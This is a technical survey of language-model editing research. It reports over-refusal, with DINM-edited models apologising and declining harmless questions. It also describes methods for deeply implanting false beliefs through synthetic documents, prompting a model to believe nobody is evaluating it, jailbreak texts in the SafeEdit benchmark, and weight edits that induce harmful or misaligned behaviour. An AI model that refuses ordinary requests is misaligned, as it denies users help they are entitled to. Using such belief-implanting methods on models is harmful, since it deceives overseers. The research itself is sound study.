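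The gap widened after 1,000 sequential QAEdit edits. In the stricter test, FT-M averaged 40% and the other methods averaged about 3%. On Llama-3-8B, FT-M's reliability was 93% in the usual test and 23% in the stricter one. Its locality in the stricter test was 0.4%, meaning it preserved almost none of the unrelated answers. GRACE preserved all of them but learned only about 2% of the new answers.

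### "Is" and "is not"

Letting the model answer freely still tests only whether it gives the new answer when it should. *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) also tests prompts where the model should not give that answer. One of the paper's edits changes the mother tongue of the French actress Danielle Darrieux to English. The edited model should complete "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is" with "English", but not when the prompt ends in "is not".

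The researchers tested nine locate-then-edit methods, including MEMIT and AlphaEdit, on four sets of edit requests. For each set, they made 2,000 edits in batches of 100 and counted how often the model produced the exact target word. They also reversed the experiment by using "is not English" as the edit request and asking the model to complete the plain statement. They then asked the edited models whether statements such as "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is English" were true or false.

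These are AlphaEdit's results on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, in percent. The second and fourth columns of figures should be low and the others high.

| Edit requests | Edit "is", ask "is" | Edit "is", ask "is not" | Edit "is not", ask "is not" | Edit "is not", ask "is" | Calls the new fact true |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CounterFact | 95.6 | 73.1 | 96.0 | 83.0 | 76.5 |
| zsRE | 94.2 | 87.5 | 93.6 | 86.8 | 70.9 |
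| MQuAKE | 91.4 | 53.4 | 89.8 | 73.2 | 33.5 |
| Wiki-Counterfact | 65.4 | 4.2 | 64.2 | 36.2 | 65.8 |

The other eight methods gave similar results. After an ordinary edit, 67% to 77% of negated CounterFact prompts and 83% to 89% of negated zsRE prompts still produced the target word.

Wiki-Counterfact is a clear exception to Liu and colleagues' claim that every method collapses on all four sets. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, only 4% to 8% of its negated prompts produced the target word, and AlphaEdit's edits did as well on true-or-false questions as on ordinary ones. Edits to this set were also less reliable to begin with. This pattern would fit the conflict Liu and colleagues see between forcing an answer and respecting the meaning of a prompt, but one dataset is weak evidence for it.

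The negation results also need a baseline. An unedited model might well complete "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not" with "French", and the paper gives no scores for unedited models on such prompts. If unedited models make this mistake as often as edited ones, the edit has made the model treat "English" exactly as it treated "French" before. The reversed experiment is less open to this objection, because an unedited model would rarely call Darrieux's mother tongue English, whereas the model usually did so after an edit specifying that it is *not* English.

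The true-or-false results were much worse on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and poor handling of negation cannot explain them. MEMIT's edits to CounterFact facts produced the new answer 93% of the time, but the model called the new fact true only 37% of the time. For AlphaEdit, the figures were 86% and 31%. These percentages exclude statements that the model called true both before and after the edit.

### The shortcut argument

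Liu and colleagues explain these failures by comparing model editing with adversarial attacks on image classifiers. An attacker can add faint noise to a photograph of a panda so that the classifier labels it a gibbon, although the picture still looks like a panda. The attacker searches for the smallest change that produces the wanted label, and that change need not have anything to do with gibbons. An editing method likewise searches for a small change to the weights that makes the model output "English". Its objective contains no cases where "English" would be wrong, so the method can meet this objective by linking "Darrieux" directly to "English", without changing what the model has learned about her.

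A transformer processes text from left to right, which makes this explanation more plausible. Its hidden state at "Darrieux" is the same whether "is" or "is not" follows, so ROME and its successors, which take their key at that token, add the same value in both cases. They choose this value to make "English" likely after the edit prompt, and only the later layers can stop it from having the same effect after "is not". There is also no particular reason for this value to make the word "true" more likely.

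This part of the explanation does not apply to fine-tuning, which can also change how the model processes "is" and "not". But fine-tuning can also lack negative examples. A model fine-tuned only on the sentence that Darrieux's mother tongue is English is given no prompt where "English" is wrong. Different training examples may therefore fix the problem. PropMEND, for instance, improved on MEND by training its editor on questions whose answers follow from the edit. Liu and colleagues tested neither fine-tuning nor trained editors, so their experiments do not support conclusions about model editing in general.

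### Prompts that bring back the old answer

The editing methods in *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing* (Xie, Cao and colleagues, 2025) include fine-tuning and MEND. The researchers call an edit superficial if the model gives the new answer to the plain prompt but returns to the old one when certain text comes first. For example, an edited model completes "The President of the United States is" with the new name, but if the question "Is Joe Biden the President of the U.S.?" precedes the prompt, the model answers "Joe Biden" again. They used three kinds of preceding text: a question like this one, a Wikipedia summary about the old answer, and the old answer repeated.

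The table shows how often edited versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct gave the old answer to CounterFact prompts, in percent.

| Method | Wikipedia summary first | Old answer repeated first | Question first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 49 | 31 | 29 |
| MEND | 35 | 34 | 34 |
| ROME | 55 | 62 | 38 |
| MEMIT | 53 | 40 | 37 |
| PMET | 70 | 67 | 39 |
| AlphaEdit | 73 | 68 | 35 |

These failure rates are not typical, because Xie and colleagues kept only prompts that had already brought back the old answer after an edit with ROME, MEMIT or MEND. That selection does not explain why AlphaEdit did worst with two of the three openings, since AlphaEdit's failures were not used to choose the prompts. Fine-tuning and MEND were less vulnerable overall but still failed in at least about a third of cases, so the weakness is not confined to locate-then-edit methods.

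To find the cause, Xie and colleagues compared the model's hidden states with and without the opening text. In the early layers, the opening text made the new answer build up more slowly at the subject's last token. The old answer overtook it only in later layers, where a few attention heads (separate units within an attention block) carried the old answer to the end of the prompt. Switching off these heads after ROME edits lowered the old answer's probability from 57% to 36% and raised the new one's from 16% to 21%.

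They conclude that these heads carry the model's original knowledge, which the edit left in place. But all three openings mention the old answer, so the heads may partly be copying a name from the prompt. A control with a different wrong name in the opening would help distinguish these explanations. The practical problem is the same either way, because users do mention outdated facts in their questions.

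### Belief depth

Slocum and colleagues ran the most demanding tests, asking whether an implanted fact behaves like one the model learned in its original training. They call this belief depth and measure it in three ways. Generality is whether the model uses the fact in tasks that involve it only indirectly. Robustness is whether the model still affirms the fact when it examines its own answer or someone argues against it. Internal representation is whether the model's hidden states for the implanted fact resemble those for statements it treats as true.

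They expected implausible facts to be harder to implant, so they sorted their 24 false facts into four grades:

| Grade | Example |
|---|---|
| After the model's training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 |
| Before the data ends | Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 |
| Subtle | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air |
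| Egregious | Gravity follows an inverse cube law |

Each fact came with several paragraphs describing a world in which it was true, including background and consequences. Slocum and colleagues implanted each fact in Llama 3.3 70B in three ways. The first used the best of 20 persuasive system prompts that Claude wrote, and the second used AlphaEdit's single-sentence edits. The third, which they call synthetic document finetuning, used LoRA training on 40,000 web texts and 40,000 invented documents, such as articles and textbook passages, that treated the fact as true.

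One false fact was that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. The generality tests had the model write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for a commercial bakery and estimate a bakery's budget for equipment maintenance. Prompted models and models trained on documents usually gave answers consistent with the false temperature, and did the same for most other facts. AlphaEdit often established one aspect or consequence of a fact but did not produce a coherent set of beliefs. Success with the most recent events is weaker evidence that an edit worked, because the unedited model already treated many of those false versions as plausible.

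In the robustness tests, models trained on invented documents mostly kept the false fact, while prompted models often gave it up. In one test, the system prompt said that the model had just learned something false and should answer from common sense and first principles. In others, the model had to find the error in a text that assumed the false fact, or defend its answer over four turns against another model. Some of the document-trained models tried to persuade their opponent with details from the documents.

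Additional reasoning made little difference. Slocum and colleagues implanted six facts in Qwen3-32B, a reasoning model, and had it write up to 1,200 tokens of reasoning before answering. The model changed its position within a single answer in at most 10% of cases. When asked about cakes, it acknowledged that 350°F was common advice but still settled on the implanted 450°F. This may be because nobody had trained the model to question what it had learned, so a future model could behave differently.

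The internal test used a probe trained on hidden states at layer 35 to tell true from false statements about ordinary facts. With both prompting and document training, the probe mostly classified the implanted statement as true and the real fact as false, except for the egregious facts. Passing this test is weak evidence that an edit is deep, because prompted models pass it but abandon the implanted fact when challenged.

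Slocum and colleagues also ran a stricter test, using probes trained on examples of implanted facts. They implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, and included 20 other facts that they had not implanted. They trained each probe on 59 of the 60 topics and tested it on the remaining one. The probes identified most of the false facts, whichever method had implanted them. They failed on the false facts that document training had implanted about events after the model's training data ends, and on three of the five it had implanted about earlier events.

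A probe may be able to pick out a fact even if the model does not treat it as false. The invented documents contained words expressing surprise much more often than ordinary web text, and the probe may have detected traces of that style.

### Where document training fails

Document training worked least well on egregious facts. A model trained to accept the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, but identified the law as false when asked to find the error in a text about it. More data helped somewhat. Models accepted plausible facts after training on 2,000 to 10,000 documents, or 1 to 5 million tokens, while results for egregious facts continued to improve up to 40,000 documents.

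The training also made models bring up the implanted fact where it didn't belong. For example, a model trained on a false fact about the approval of Relyvrio, a drug for the nerve disease ALS, mentioned the drug when asked what to consider in choosing a career in health policy. The 40,000 web texts were included to reduce this effect, as was a short tag at the start of each invented document, which the model received as input but was not trained to produce. Even with both measures, the model mentioned the subject of the implanted fact somewhat more often than the original model did.

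Another result casts doubt on whether these models weigh evidence at all. Slocum and colleagues added a notice to every document saying that it was synthetic and meant to make a language model believe something false. When asked, the model could recognise from the notice that the documents were untrustworthy, but training on them still implanted all but the egregious facts about as well as before. Training failed to implant the facts only when it consisted of conversations in which the model was instructed to pretend that the fact was true. Deep belief in this sense therefore comes from repeated and varied exposure and does not require the model to find the source credible.

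### Is the comparison fair to AlphaEdit?

Document training used far more text per fact than AlphaEdit did. But giving AlphaEdit many rewrites of each sentence did not consistently improve its results, so a lack of repetition alone does not explain its failure.

A more serious handicap is that AlphaEdit needs each edit to have a subject and a target, and some sentences in the stories are hard to fit into that form. One was that the 2022 Kansas abortion amendment passed by a narrow margin of 52% to 48%. If the subject is only "the amendment", the model cannot connect the edit with the rest of the story. If the edit includes all the context, the key at the subject's last token reflects much more than the subject. Slocum and colleagues tried to balance the two, and found this the hardest part of using the method. Their results are good evidence that AlphaEdit is a poor way to implant a story,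 but weaker evidence about a simple change such as moving Gazi University to Glasgow. The negation and true-or-false tests suggest, though, that such edits are often shallow too.

The comparison also changes both the training material and the part of the network that the method may alter. Two further experiments suggest that the material explains the difference in results. In the first, Slocum and colleagues always trained on 40,000 texts but varied the number of different prompts used to generate them. Models trained only on paraphrases of the original description did about as well on direct questions as those trained on varied documents, but much worse on indirect ones. In the second, they reduced the rank of the LoRA adapters from 64 to one. The rank-one adapters did much worse after one pass over the documents but recovered after ten. Even very small changes to the weights can therefore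 implant a fact deeply if the training is long and varied enough. Training a single layer on the same documents would show more directly whether a localised edit can do this.

### Training a model to accept facts from its prompt

Document training needs a new training run for every set of facts. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, tried to replace these runs with a single one. They trained a model on documents about many false facts, placing the relevant fact in a marked field of the prompt before each document. They wanted the model to treat any new fact in that field as its own knowledge, so that researchers could test how it behaves under many false beliefs, such as the belief that nobody is evaluating it.

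The main measure is the belief rate, the share of responses that act on the fact and never mention the prompt as its source. On simple questions about facts that were not in the training data, the belief rate of Qwen3-8B rose from 0.09 before training to 0.65 with 100 training facts and 0.86 with 10,000. The same generator wrote both the training and test facts, which probably made the task easier. On facts from two public datasets, the rate was about 0.16 after 100 training facts and 0.6 after 4,000.

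The model came close to models trained separately on each fact on questions about consequences and on rough estimates. It was weaker when a user pushed back twice and claimed that authoritative sources said the opposite. A further stage of reinforcement learning rewarded the model for using the fact without mentioning the prompt, and raised the belief rate again. Sutradhar and Roger warn that this may only have taught the model to stop mentioning its source.

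They therefore also checked whether the model's middle layers made words such as "false" and "wrong" more likely as it answered. In the original model, these words often appeared when the prompt contained a false fact, but in the trained model they appeared no more often for a false fact than for a true one. This supports the behavioural results, though a model could represent a fact as false without any of these words appearing.

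One clear advantage of training on many facts in a shared run was that the model kept most of its ability to tell real things from invented ones, such as a made-up mineral called orrenite. Models trained on documents about a single fact got worse at this.

It is less clear that the method will work on larger models. Slocum and colleagues found that larger models, up to 72 billion parameters, held separately implanted facts at least as firmly as smaller ones. When Sutradhar and Roger trained a 27-billion-parameter model to accept facts from its prompt, it acted on about 90% of them, but it usually cited the prompt, and it acted without doing so at most 20% of the time.

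## Removing toxic responses (DINM)

ROME and its successors depend on a named subject, but a request for help with a crime can take many forms and need not name one. *Detoxifying Large Language Models via Knowledge Editing* (Wang, Zhang et al., 2024) adapts localised editing to such requests. Its method, DINM (Detoxifying with Intraoperative Neural Monitoring), changes one matrix using one example and aims to make the model refuse every kind of harmful request. The paper defines a toxic response as any answer that complies with a harmful request or uses abusive language.

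### One layer and one example

An edit starts from a harmful request $X$, an unsafe response that complies with it and a safe response that refuses. The program runs both responses through the model, compares the hidden states after each layer and picks the layer where they are furthest apart:

$$\ell^* = \arg\max_\ell \; \| h_\ell^{\text{safe}} - h_\ell^{\text{unsafe}} \|.$$

DINM then changes only the down-projection matrix of that layer. In Llama-2-7B-Chat, which has 32 layers, the edited layer was layer 29 for 1,147 of the 1,350 test requests, layer 30 for 182 and layer 32 for 21. In Mistral-7B-v0.1 it was always the last layer. Edits to facts usually work best in much earlier layers.

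The distance may favour late layers for a reason unrelated to toxicity. Hidden states tend to grow longer as each layer adds to them. If both states double in length without changing direction, the distance between them also doubles, though they are no easier to tell apart.

DINM tunes the chosen matrix for ten steps of gradient descent on the loss

$$L = -0.1\,\log P_{W'}(Y_{\text{safe}} \mid X, S) + \mathrm{KL}\big(P_{W'}(\cdot \mid q, S) \,\|\, P_W(\cdot \mid q, S)\big).$$

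The first term makes the refusal more likely. The second protects ordinary answers by comparing the edited model with the original on a harmless request $q$, such as a question about the pros and cons of listening to loud music. $S$ is a short instruction that DINM appends to every user's message, telling the model to answer correctly if the request is reasonable.

### The SafeEdit benchmark

To test the method, Wang and colleagues built SafeEdit, which covers nine categories of harm, including illegal activity, bias and breaches of privacy. GPT-4 wrote 60 harmful questions for each category, and the researchers combined these with adversarial text meant to get around a model's safety training. The test set pairs each of 90 questions with each of 15 such texts, for a total of 1,350 prompts.

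Defence success is the share of edited prompts that get a safe response after the edit, so it corresponds to reliability. Defence generalisation tests four variations on the edited prompt: the harmful question alone, the same question with different adversarial text, a different question with the same text, and a different question with different text. A classifier trained on 1,800 hand-labelled responses classifies responses as safe or unsafe with about 97% accuracy.

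Wang and colleagues measured the fluency of the responses to harmful prompts with a score that falls when a model repeats itself. They tested general ability after a single edit by having the model answer trivia questions and summarise news articles.

| Model and method | Defence success | New question and new text | Average generalisation | Fluency | Trivia | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
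| Llama-2-7B-Chat, unedited | 44.4 | 21.2 | 43.5 | 6.66 | 55.2 | 22.3 |
| Fine-tuning one layer (FT-L) | 97.7 | 38.8 | 74.0 | 6.44 | 55.7 | 22.4 |
| Ext-Sub | – | 46.8 | 58.9 | 4.14 | 55.4 | 23.6 |
| MEND | 92.9 | 30.9 | 62.5 | 5.80 | 55.3 | 22.4 |
| DINM | 96.0 | 77.5 | 86.7 | 5.28 | 53.4 | 20.2 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.1, unedited | 41.3 | 48.7 | 47.3 | 5.34 | 51.2 | 16.4 |
| Fine-tuning one layer (FT-L) | 69.9 | 51.8 | 57.4 | 5.20 | 56.3 | 16.8 |
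| Ext-Sub | – | 41.8 | 53.1 | 4.29 | 49.7 | 18.4 |
| MEND | 88.7 | 56.4 | 66.1 | 4.42 | 54.8 | 17.7 |
| DINM | 95.4 | 93.6 | 96.8 | 4.58 | 47.5 | 13.0 |

Ext-Sub trains one model on helpful instructions and one on toxic ones, and uses the difference between them to remove the toxic part. It does not edit the model separately for each prompt, so it has no score for defence success.

DINM generalised far better than the other methods. An edit based on a request in one category of harm also protected against the other eight, with success rates above 70% on Llama-2 and 95% on Mistral. Such broad transfer from one example could mean that the edit found something common to all harmful requests, or that it taught the model to refuse almost anything. There were early signs of the second explanation, as edited models usually apologised and declined to answer when asked which city is the seat of the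 International Criminal Court. They also tended to repeat the same sentence.

### How much of the gain comes from the edit

Much of DINM's gain came from the instruction $S$. Appending it without changing any weights raised the average of the five safety scores from 46% to 72% on Mistral, about half of the total gain, and from 44% to 65% on Llama-2. The other editing methods apparently did not use it. When Wang and colleagues removed it from DINM, the score for a new question with new adversarial text fell to 52% on Llama-2 and 61% on Mistral. These scores are still higher than those of the best other method on each model, but only by four or five points.

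The term that protects ordinary answers had little effect. Without it, trivia scores fell by 1.5 points on Mistral and rose by 1.4 on Llama-2.

Wang and colleagues also report that choosing the layer at random lowered Mistral's average safety score from 97% to 68%. However, the random layer was the first one, which was the worst of the three alternatives they tried. Layer 15 scored 77% and layer 31 scored 78%. The last layer was clearly the best of the four, but layer 31, just before it, did hardly better than layer 15, about halfway down. Perhaps the last layer works well because no later layer can alter what it adds.

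### Fine-tuning, DPO and the toxic region

Wang and colleagues compared DINM with two standard ways of making a model safer. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model on safe responses, usually changing all the weights. DPO (direct preference optimisation) then trains the fine-tuned model on pairs of responses, making the safe one more likely than the unsafe one. Both methods used SafeEdit's training set, while DINM made one edit. The safety score below averages results on plain harmful questions and wholly new adversarial prompts from a separate test set.

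| Method | Llama-2, safety | Llama-2, trivia | Mistral, safety | Mistral, trivia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 65.9 | 55.2 | 48.0 | 51.2 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 81.3 | 54.6 | 87.5 | 10.3 |
| DPO | 84.2 | 50.1 | 93.7 | 6.1 |
| DINM | 92.2 | 51.6 | 97.1 | 42.9 |

DINM's Llama-2 score is an average over three edits, and the paper's appendix gives 88.2 for what appears to be the same average. Scores for the individual edits ranged from 84.3, about the same as DPO, to 92.8, so the result depends on which example is used for the edit. On Mistral, fine-tuning and DPO almost destroyed the model's ability to answer trivia questions, so they are weak baselines for that model.

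The paper's explanation is that fine-tuning and DPO bypass the toxic part of the model, whereas DINM alters it. To test this, the researchers trained a probe to recognise toxic comments from the last layer's hidden states and measured the similarity between the probe's direction and the columns of the edited matrix. Fine-tuning and DPO hardly changed this similarity but shifted the keys entering the matrix considerably. DINM reduced the similarity by 2.72% and did not shift the keys.

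DINM leaves every earlier weight fixed, so the keys entering the edited matrix cannot change for a given input, and the absence of a shift is therefore not evidence for the theory. The 2.72% is a real measurement, but it is small, and the experiment does not show that it causes the refusals. Wang and colleagues call the mechanism hypothetical.

Independent work supports the claim about DPO. *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (2026) cites Lee and colleagues, who found that DPO leaves toxic value vectors in place and adds small changes throughout the network that bypass them. The same paper reports poor results from adapting RMU, an existing unlearning method, to toxicity. It then uses an objective that covers several layers because toxicity is spread across them. *Model Editing as a Robust and Denoised variant of DPO* (2024) also found toxicity encoded in similar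 ways across the layers of GPT-2. Its method edits the upper half of the network, and the effects of the individual layers add up. These results make it unlikely that toxicity resides in a single matrix, although one layer may be enough to trigger a refusal.

### Subtracting a toxicity vector

A whole-network edit can avoid the choice of layer altogether. Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, first made a model worse on purpose. They fine-tuned GPT-2 Large on toxic internet comments and recorded how every weight had changed. This difference is the task vector, $\tau$, and they subtracted a multiple of it from the original weights:

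$$\tau = \theta_{\text{toxic}} - \theta_{\text{original}}, \qquad \theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_{\text{original}} - \lambda\tau.$$

If toxic training moves a weight from 0.50 to 0.56, then with $\lambda = 0.5$ the edit sets it to 0.47. The researchers chose $\lambda$ using validation data.

The test measured whether the model wrote offensive text without being asked to, not whether it complied with harmful requests. A classifier judged 4.8% of 1,000 generated texts toxic before the edit and 0.8% after it, while perplexity on Wikipedia text rose only from 16.4 to 16.9. Ordinary fine-tuning on non-toxic comments left 1.8% of texts toxic and raised perplexity to 17.2. A random vector of the same size had no effect, so the direction of the change matters.

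Another baseline, gradient ascent, trained the model to make toxic comments less likely. It reduced the number of toxic texts to zero but raised perplexity above ten billion, because the model could no longer write coherent text. Gradient ascent would still have ranked first if a toxicity classifier had been the only measure.

Subtraction worked less well on a larger model. Damirchi, Abbasnejad and colleagues (2025) argue in *Decomposing Task Vectors for Refined Model Editing* that training on toxic comments also changes parts of a model needed for other text, so subtracting the whole vector removes useful abilities. They compared the toxicity vector with task vectors from seven other versions of Llama-2-7B, trained on material such as physics books and general instructions. If the toxicity vector changes a layer's output along two directions and the physics vector changes it along one of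 them, the method treats that direction as shared and subtracts only the change along the other. In practice, directions rarely match exactly, so the method treats them as shared if they match closely enough.

| Llama-2-7B | ToxiGen (toxicity) | RealToxicityPrompts (toxicity) | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 79.1 | 51.4 | 35.9 |
| Whole task vector subtracted | 73.1 | 17.3 | 31.5 |
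| Model Surgery | 39.9 | 5.2 | 34.9 |
| Unique part subtracted | 32.1 | 5.9 | 34.2 to 34.7 |

The range arises because Damirchi and colleagues made a separate vector from each toxicity dataset. Performance on their control tasks fell less as they compared the toxicity vector with more of the other models, which supports their explanation. Model Surgery, an earlier method, uses probes to find the relevant rows of the weight matrices. It did about as well overall, so reducing offensive text does not require editing the whole network.

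*Steering Language Models with Weight Arithmetic* removes the unwanted part differently, by training two models on narrow sets of examples. One learns a behaviour and the other learns its opposite, and the difference between them gives the direction:

$$w = (\theta_+ - \theta_{\text{original}}) - (\theta_- - \theta_{\text{original}}) = \theta_+ - \theta_-.$$

Changes that both models share, such as adapting to the length or topic of the examples, cancel out. The experiments used this to reduce sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, and to induce misaligned behaviour. The effects often carried over to new situations better than those of activation steering, which adds a vector to the hidden states while the model runs. The tests for side effects used narrow multiple-choice questions, so they could have missed damage to longer answers.

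### Refusing harmless requests

In early 2025, the survey *Bring Your Own Knowledge* (Wang, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) still described DINM's effect on general abilities as slight. Three months later, *Adaptive Detoxification* (Lu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) added a missing test to SafeEdit, which gives the original and edited models harmless requests and scores how similar their answers are in meaning. The table gives the average defence generalisation followed by this similarity score, both out of 100.

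| Method | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Llama-2-7B-Chat | Mistral-7B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning one layer (FT-L) | 90.6 / 64.7 | 74.0 / 76.0 | 19.8 / 95.4 |
| WISE | 78.1 / 61.4 | 57.8 / 75.0 | 25.1 / 82.9 |
| DINM | 99.4 / 3.9 | 86.7 / 13.6 | 74.0 / 66.2 |
| ToxEdit | 98.6 / 95.4 | 98.7 / 98.0 | 98.0 / 94.6 |

On Llama-3, DINM blocked nearly every harmful prompt but also ruined the model's answers to nearly all harmless ones. When asked what a sick person might like to eat, the edited model apologised repeatedly and gave no suggestions. The original tests could not have revealed this problem, because the model's trivia score fell by less than two points.

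Lu and colleagues' own method, ToxEdit, edits a copy of the down-projection matrix and keeps the original. A simple classifier reads the hidden state at a middle layer and sends the computation through the edited copy only if the request looks harmful. When they removed the classifier and always used the edited copy, similarity on Llama-3 fell from 95.4 to 6.7. The edit is therefore as destructive as DINM's, and only the classifier protects ordinary answers, much as in MEMOIR. When the classifier was trained on examples from a different collection, ToxEdit still blocked nearly all harmful prompts, but similarity was only about 65.

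### Repetition, further edits and later training

A safety classifier can also misclassify nonsense as a refusal. Dong, Tang and colleagues (2026) call this pseudo-detoxification in *On the Robustness of Knowledge Editing for Detoxification*. They applied DINM to six models and counted a response as a failure if it repeated the same words or phrases. On 50 test prompts, unsafe responses almost disappeared, but Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Ministral-8B produced almost only repetition. Only Qwen2-7B gave safe answers without noticeable repetition.

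This first test put Mistral at a disadvantage because it used a learning rate 50 times higher than Wang and colleagues had chosen for that model. Dong and colleagues then tried a range of learning rates and numbers of steps. Weaker edits caused less repetition but left many responses unsafe, so better settings reduce the problem without removing it.

To test whether edits accumulate, they also made ten DINM edits in sequence, with settings tuned for each model, and retested all ten prompts after each edit. Failures decreased steadily only on Llama-2-7B. Three models fell into severe repetition, and Ministral-8B gave more unsafe responses as the edits interfered with one another. Even Qwen2-7B got worse after the eighth edit. The test used only one random order of ten prompts, but a dependable method should work in any order. Edits made in English also gave little protection in other languages,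 again with Qwen2-7B as the main exception.

A company may also fine-tune an edited model for some other purpose. In *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?*, Cheng, Youssef and colleagues (2025) tested whether factual edits survive unrelated fine-tuning. After 1,000 zsRE edits to Llama-2-7B with AlphaEdit, edit success fell from 93% to 50% when they trained the model on commonsense questions with LoRA, and to 24% when they trained all its weights. Results varied widely, and MEMIT's edits to GPT-J survived full fine-tuning almost intact. *Retention analysis of edited knowledge after fine-tuning* (2025) likewise found that survival depends on the editing method.

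Neither study included edits against toxicity, but one of Cheng and colleagues' results suggests that further training could erase DINM's edits. Training only the unedited layers erased more edits than training every layer. Changing a lower layer alters the keys that reach the edited matrix, and DINM's matrix has at least 28 layers below it.

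## Changing moral judgements, personality and stated opinions

To apply a method built for facts to an attitude, researchers first rewrite the attitude in the form of a fact, as in these examples:

| What the edit changes | In place of the subject | In place of the object |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | A situation, such as discussing who did what in a group project | An action, such as giving credit to teammates |
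| Moral judgement | An action | A verdict, such as "wrong" |
| Personality | A topic, such as the band Coldplay | A trait, such as neuroticism |
| A politician's opinion | The politician and an issue, such as taxes on the wealthy | "Supports" or "opposes" |

This makes a request precise enough to edit and score, but it covers only a small part of an attitude. Someone who disapproves of lying can usually explain why, disapproves of it in many situations and recognises exceptions.

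### Moral judgements

Huang, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Model Editing as a Double-Edged Sword*, edited models' behaviour and moral judgements. A behaviour-as-target edit changes the action a model chooses in a given situation, while a judgement-as-target edit changes its verdict on a given action. Their test set, BehaviorBench, has 1,001 scenarios in three tiers, based on psychological theories of moral development.

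| Tier | Scenarios | Content |
|---|---|---|
| Moral sensitivity | 100 | Everyday social norms |
| Moral judgement | 800 | Fairly clear cases, including short ethical problems and scenes from text-based games |
| Moral agency | 101 | Dilemmas with no obvious right answer |

The researchers edited behaviour using the 201 scenarios that offer a choice between two actions, and edited judgements using the other 800. They call the edited models agents, but the models only answer questions about what they would do or how they judge an action.

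Some of the moral content is lost when a dilemma is turned into an edit request. GPT-4.1 shortened each two-choice scenario to a phrase and wrote a question containing that exact phrase, so that ROME had a subject to take its key from. In one scenario, a doctor's patient is terminally ill and can no longer speak, and the family has asked the doctor to end the patient's suffering. The shortened version is "doctor asked to euthanize non-communicative terminal patient". It omits the family's request and the patient's suffering, which many people would consider essential.

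The target answer can also avoid the dilemma. In Huang and colleagues' main illustration, before the edit, the model responds to an order to attack a sniper near civilians by throwing a grenade. After the edit, it answers, "I neutralize the threat without endangering innocent lives." This describes a good outcome but not what the soldier should do if no option achieves it.

The researchers found that ROME and FT-M had consistently high efficacy (reliability) on open-weight models such as Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B. In-context editing, which puts the wanted answer in the prompt and changes no weights, gave more variable results. Edits towards harmful behaviour also worked, and most of the published tests of wider effects used such edits.

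### One edit and many judgements

Huang and colleagues also made a single edit and retested the model on other scenarios. Moral accuracy, the share of answers that match the dataset's labels, shifted in all three tiers, and they concluded that one edit can change a model's moral alignment as a whole. Judgements about justice and virtue shifted most, and those about duties least.

Whether this is useful generalisation or failed locality depends on the edit's scope. The paper's formula requires all answers outside the edited scenario to stay the same, and by that standard the shift is a failure. Someone who wants a more honest model might still welcome some of it. A model that learns to credit its teammates should perhaps also become more honest about its qualifications, but the edit gives no reason for its answer about euthanasia to change. To separate the two effects, researchers could sort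 the test scenarios by how closely they relate to the edit and make control edits with no moral content.

The labels make the shift harder to interpret. Each dataset has about as many acceptable actions as unacceptable ones, so a model that judges every action unacceptable scores about 50%. A fall to 50% could therefore mean the edit taught the model to repeat one verdict. Only a score well below 50% would indicate its judgements had reversed. In the third tier, some answers that count as errors may be reasonable disagreements. For example, the dataset labels refusing euthanasia as the good action even though it classifies the dilemma as highly ambiguous.

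An earlier experiment makes unwanted spillover more plausible. *Can Editing LLMs Inject Harm?* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2024) reports that using ROME to insert one biased sentence about gender into Llama-3-8B raised the model's bias scores for gender, race, religion and sexual orientation. A claim about gender implies nothing about religion, so this edit went beyond its scope.

General damage to the model could also have lowered moral accuracy. Huang and colleagues checked this on Llama-3-8B with four tests of knowledge and reasoning. No score moved by more than 1.2 points on average over five edits, so a general collapse is unlikely for this model.

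The table reporting these results gives the unedited model 99.6% on GSM8K's arithmetic problems and 62.2% on BoolQ's yes-or-no questions. *Towards Effective Model Editing for LLM Personalization* (Huang, Cui and colleagues, 2025), a later paper with the same first author, gives the same model 62.0% on GSM8K and 99.4% on BoolQ. At least one of the tables probably has mislabelled columns. Editing barely changed the scores in any column, so the conclusion still holds, but it is based on short answers from a single model.

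### From sentiment to personality

The work on personality grew out of an experiment in which Mitchell and colleagues used SERAC to change a dialogue model's sentiment about a topic. They collected 15,989 topics and had a larger dialogue model write ten positive and ten negative replies for each. In one example, the small model replied that it loved bananas before an edit meant to make it negative about them, and that they were too sweet afterwards.

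The new sentiment did not always come with sensible reasons. After an edit in favour of vaccines, one reply called them a good thing and continued, "i don't agree with them, but i understand why". SERAC also left the original model's attitude unchanged, because a separate model wrote the reply when SERAC's classifier detected an edited topic. This protects other topics very well, but the quality of replies on edited topics depends on the separate model.

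Mao, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Editing Personality For Large Language Models*, replaced positive and negative sentiment with three personality traits: neuroticism, extraversion and agreeableness. Each edit targets one trait on one topic. For example, after an edit towards neuroticism on the topic of Coldplay, the model might reply that the hype around the band is a little overwhelming. GPT-4 wrote sample opinions on 2,000 topics, and a classifier trained on checked examples filtered them.

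The edit's scope is the chosen topic, so answers about every other topic should stay the same. This makes locality easy to define, but it conflicts with the ordinary meaning of personality, since someone with an anxious personality is anxious about many topics, not only about one such as Coldplay.

Mao and colleagues scored each edit in two ways. The first score, taken from Mitchell and colleagues, compares the probabilities the edited model assigns to prewritten replies with the right and the wrong trait. For the second, they had the model generate a reply and used a classifier to identify its trait. The table gives both scores in percent. IKE adds worked examples to the prompt.

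| Method | Llama-2-7B-Chat, probability score | Llama-2-7B-Chat, trait in own text | GPT-J, probability score | GPT-J, trait in own text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEND | 48.6 | 29.8 | 55.5 | 35.5 |
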